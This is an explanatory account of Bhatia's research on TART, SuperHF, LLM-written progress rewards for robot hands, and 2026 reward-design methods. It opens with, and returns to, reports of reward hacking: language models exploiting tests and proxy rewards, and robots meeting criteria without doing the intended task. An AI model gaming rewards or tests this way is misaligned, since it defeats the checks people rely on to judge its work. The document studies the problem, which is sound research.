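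Reward hacking is now a practical problem in language models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies conflict on whether they cheat more often. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that use software tools and recorded exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

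## Work at Stanford on language models and automated reward design

Most of Bhatia's papers with Ré's group deal with tasks that have known right answers. He returned to the question of what to reward in two papers, one on human feedback and one on rewards that a language model helps write.

### Information that in-context learning fails to use

In-context learning lets one language model handle every task, but it is usually less accurate than fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights using labelled examples of each task. In their 2023 paper on TART, Bhatia and colleagues found a gap of up to 30 percentage points even when both methods got the same examples. The limited room in the prompt, which many researchers had blamed, therefore did not fully explain the gap.

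To find the cause, they looked at the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each text. They fitted a logistic regression to these numbers. This is a simple classifier that weights the numbers, adds them up and turns the total into a probability. The gap then splits into two parts:

fine-tuned − in-context = (fine-tuned − regression) + (regression − in-context)

Suppose fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the regression 80% and in-context learning 60%. The regression shows that the representations already held most of the information the task needed, so 20 of the 25 percentage points between fine-tuning and in-context learning come from the model's failure to use that information. In tests with three small models on six yes-or-no tasks, this failure accounted for up to 79% of the gap. The paper calls it a lack of "reasoning", in the narrow sense that the models were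 bad at finding a dividing line between two groups of data points.

TART's remedy is a separate Transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, with only 22 million parameters. It trains entirely on made-up problems. For each problem, a program draws 16 random weights, w, and a series of random points, x, with 16 coordinates each. It labels a point "yes" with probability

σ(10 w·x)

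where σ converts any number into a probability. Points on one side of a dividing plane therefore mostly get "yes" and points on the other side mostly get "no". The small Transformer reads the points in order and has to predict each label from the earlier examples. Every problem has new weights, so memorizing one dividing plane is useless and the network has to learn how to find one. On new synthetic problems, its probabilities came within 2% of those from a regression fitted to each problem.

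On real text, TART uses the original language model to compute a representation of each labelled example. A standard compression method reduces each representation to 16 numbers. The small Transformer then takes these numbers with their labels, followed by the new text's numbers, and predicts the missing label. Neither network needs further training.

The order of the examples can cause problems because a language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of each example reflects only the ones before it. Bhatia and co-authors fixed this by computing each example's representation with all the other examples placed before it, which consistently improved accuracy.

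#### How well TART worked

The main tests used three models with 125 to 560 million parameters on 14 yes-or-no tasks, including spam detection and the classification of news topics and film reviews. On average, TART was 18.4 points more accurate than in-context learning and 3.4 points more accurate than adapters, which are small classifiers trained for each task on top of an unchanged model. It was 3.1 points less accurate than full fine-tuning. On RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks, a 125-million-parameter model with TART scored 63.4%. BLOOM and GPT-3, which each have more than 1,000 times as many parameters, scored 59.5% and 67.3%. The same small Transformer also worked on representations of images and speech.

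The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the accuracies for the smallest model, GPT-Neo, with 18 examples:

| Task | In-context learning | TART | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One news topic against the rest | 55.2% | 79.0% | 72.4% |
| Spam text messages | 73.6% | 86.9% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 54.2% | 54.4% | 71.5% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.0% | 53.5% | 68.9% |

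TART did little better than chance on film reviews. Adapters did no better, which suggests that this model's representations did not hold the necessary information in a form a simple classifier could use. The central finding therefore holds better for classifying topics and spam than for sentiment, at least for a very small model given texts cut to 100 characters.

Bhatia and colleagues also proved a bound on TART's error on real text. The bound has three parts: the distance between real representations and the synthetic data, a term that shrinks as the number of synthetic problems grows, and the error left after training. Generating more synthetic problems takes almost no effort, but it cannot reduce the distance from real text.

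The largest language model tested had 6 billion parameters. At that size, TART scored 2.2 points below fine-tuning, compared with 7.5 points below at 125 million parameters. The experiments don't show whether today's much larger models have the same weakness.

### Prompts, training data and cheaper attention

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022; Bhatia sixth of nine authors) describes a method in which a model turns each task into several open questions and its answers are combined. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-3's original few-example scores on 15 of 20 benchmarks. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023; Bhatia third of seven) presents a way to choose training data according to which skills help a model learn others. Training on 1 billion tokens (pieces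 of text) chosen this way gave better results than training on 3 billion sampled evenly across sources. The method in *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine*, the 2024 attention paper with Kumbong, imitates standard attention; dblp lists Bhatia second of its four authors.

### Human feedback without reinforcement learning

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which learns from pairwise comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on this proxy reward, which can lead to reward hacking. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain et al., 2023), on which Bhatia was sixth of seven authors, keeps the reward model but replaces the reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to each question, typically 16, and trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as if a person had supplied it. It then repeats the process,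 with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Without the penalty, the model earned the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar. With it, the rewards were slightly lower and the answers stayed almost as varied as before training. This is good evidence that the penalty prevents one form of reward hacking. But the researchers measured only how similar the answers were, and that measure would not detect a model that exploited flaws in the reward model in many different ways. SuperHF took about six times as long to train as reinforcement learning, though it needed much less tuning.

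### Rewards from a measure of progress

A robot can learn from a reward for success alone, such as one point for taking the cap off a bottle, but it may never succeed by chance. Engineers therefore add rewards for partial steps and spend a lot of time balancing them. Eureka, a 2023 method by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, uses a language model to do this work. The model writes a batch of reward functions, a robot trains on each, and the model uses the results to write better ones. Each task takes 80 reward functions, and therefore 80 training runs.

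*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett et al., 2024), on which Bhatia was fourth of six authors, gives GPT-4 Turbo the easier job of writing a progress function, a short program that measures how far the robot has got with its task. The model receives a one-sentence task description, the simulator's variables and three helper functions for distances and rotations. For a task in which two robot hands turn a cup, its program reports the average distance from the hands to the handles and the angle between the cup and its target position, both of which should decrease as the robot makes progress.

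A fixed rule then cuts these measurements into bins, 20 for the grip and 1,000 for the turn, and the training program counts how often the robot visits each bin. The robot earns a bonus for every visit:

bonus ∝ 1/√(visits to that bin)

After 4 visits the bonus is 1/2 of its initial size, and after 100 visits it is 1/10. Early in training, the hands mostly wave about far from the cup, so the bonus for those bins soon becomes small. The bonus for reaching the handles stays large because the robot rarely does it. Once the robot often grips the cup, the rare bins are the ones where the cup has begun to turn. The rule puts everything worse than the starting range into one bin, whose bonus quickly shrinks, so that the robot isn't rewarded for long for the novelty of moving backwards. The robot also receives the benchmark's usual reward for success.

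Counting visits makes the method less sensitive to scale. If a reward added a distance to an angle, the larger number could dominate the total. Bins only have to separate states that matter for the task. When Sarukkai and co-authors used the progress measurements directly as rewards, average success was 0.45, compared with 0.59 for the full method. Generic bins made without a language model averaged 0.34. Both alternatives had only one training run per task, while the full method had five.

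#### The test on two-handed tasks

The 0.59 is an average over the 20 tasks in Bi-DexHands, a simulated benchmark in which two robot hands do things like open scissors and lift a pot. The researchers trained a robot on each of 4 progress functions per task and kept the best. Eureka's published results, from 80 candidate rewards per task, average about 0.56.

That the new method needed fewer training runs is a stronger result than its higher average success rate, which depends heavily on one task. It removed a bottle cap 94% of the time, compared with 32% for Eureka. Without that task, both methods average 57%. Eureka was much better at lifting a pot, succeeding 70% of the time compared with 22% for the new method.

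Further tests showed that a language model can easily get a measure of progress wrong. Without the helper functions, GPT-4 Turbo included the object's speed in its measure for a catching task, and success fell from 76% to zero. When it had to write the bins itself, it misjudged the range of the measurements for the cup task, and success fell from 97% to zero.

The benchmark's criterion served as the success reward, the basis for choosing the best of the four candidates and the score for the final policy. In one task, the description asks the robot to put an object into a bucket, but the criterion accepts any position within 0.2 units of the bucket, so a robot that left the object beside the bucket might pass. The test shows that the method can find policies that meet a given criterion, but not that its rewards capture what people want. The 2022 reward hacking study, by contrast, scored agents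 on a separate true reward. Eureka has a similar limitation. It can refine a reward function but cannot define good performance on its own, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out.

### Automated reward design in 2026

Newer methods have improved the search for rewards. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saved and reused the useful parts of earlier reward functions. Their method averaged 0.708 on ten of the Bi-DexHands tasks, against 0.664 when they ran Eureka themselves. These scores are not comparable with the 0.59 from 2024, because the newer study used a newer language model, a different set of tasks and different training. The method also trained on about 80 candidates per task, so it lacked the earlier method's efficiency.

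Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, also have a language model write progress functions, but they reward changes in progress:

reward for a step = γ × (progress after) − (progress before)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. If it were exactly 1, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 would add 0.2 to the reward and moving back would subtract 0.2, so the robot could not gain reward by going back and forth. The robot also gets a bonus for success, and the best policy is the same as it would be with that bonus alone, even if the progress function is poor. A poor function can still slow learning, and the guarantee doesn't help if the definition of success is wrong.

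*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that behaviour can earn a high reward without being what people asked for. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot may earn a high reward for speed by pulling itself forward with its front legs and dragging its back legs. A video model describes what looks wrong in the trained robot's behaviour, and language models use this description and the record of earlier attempts to revise the reward.

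They then asked people to compare the results with those of other methods on three ways of moving. People preferred ROOT's robots in 51% to 63% of comparisons, an almost negligible to moderate advantage. Automated judges were less reliable. Three video models gave one competing method an average of 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, although its measured trot quality was 0%.
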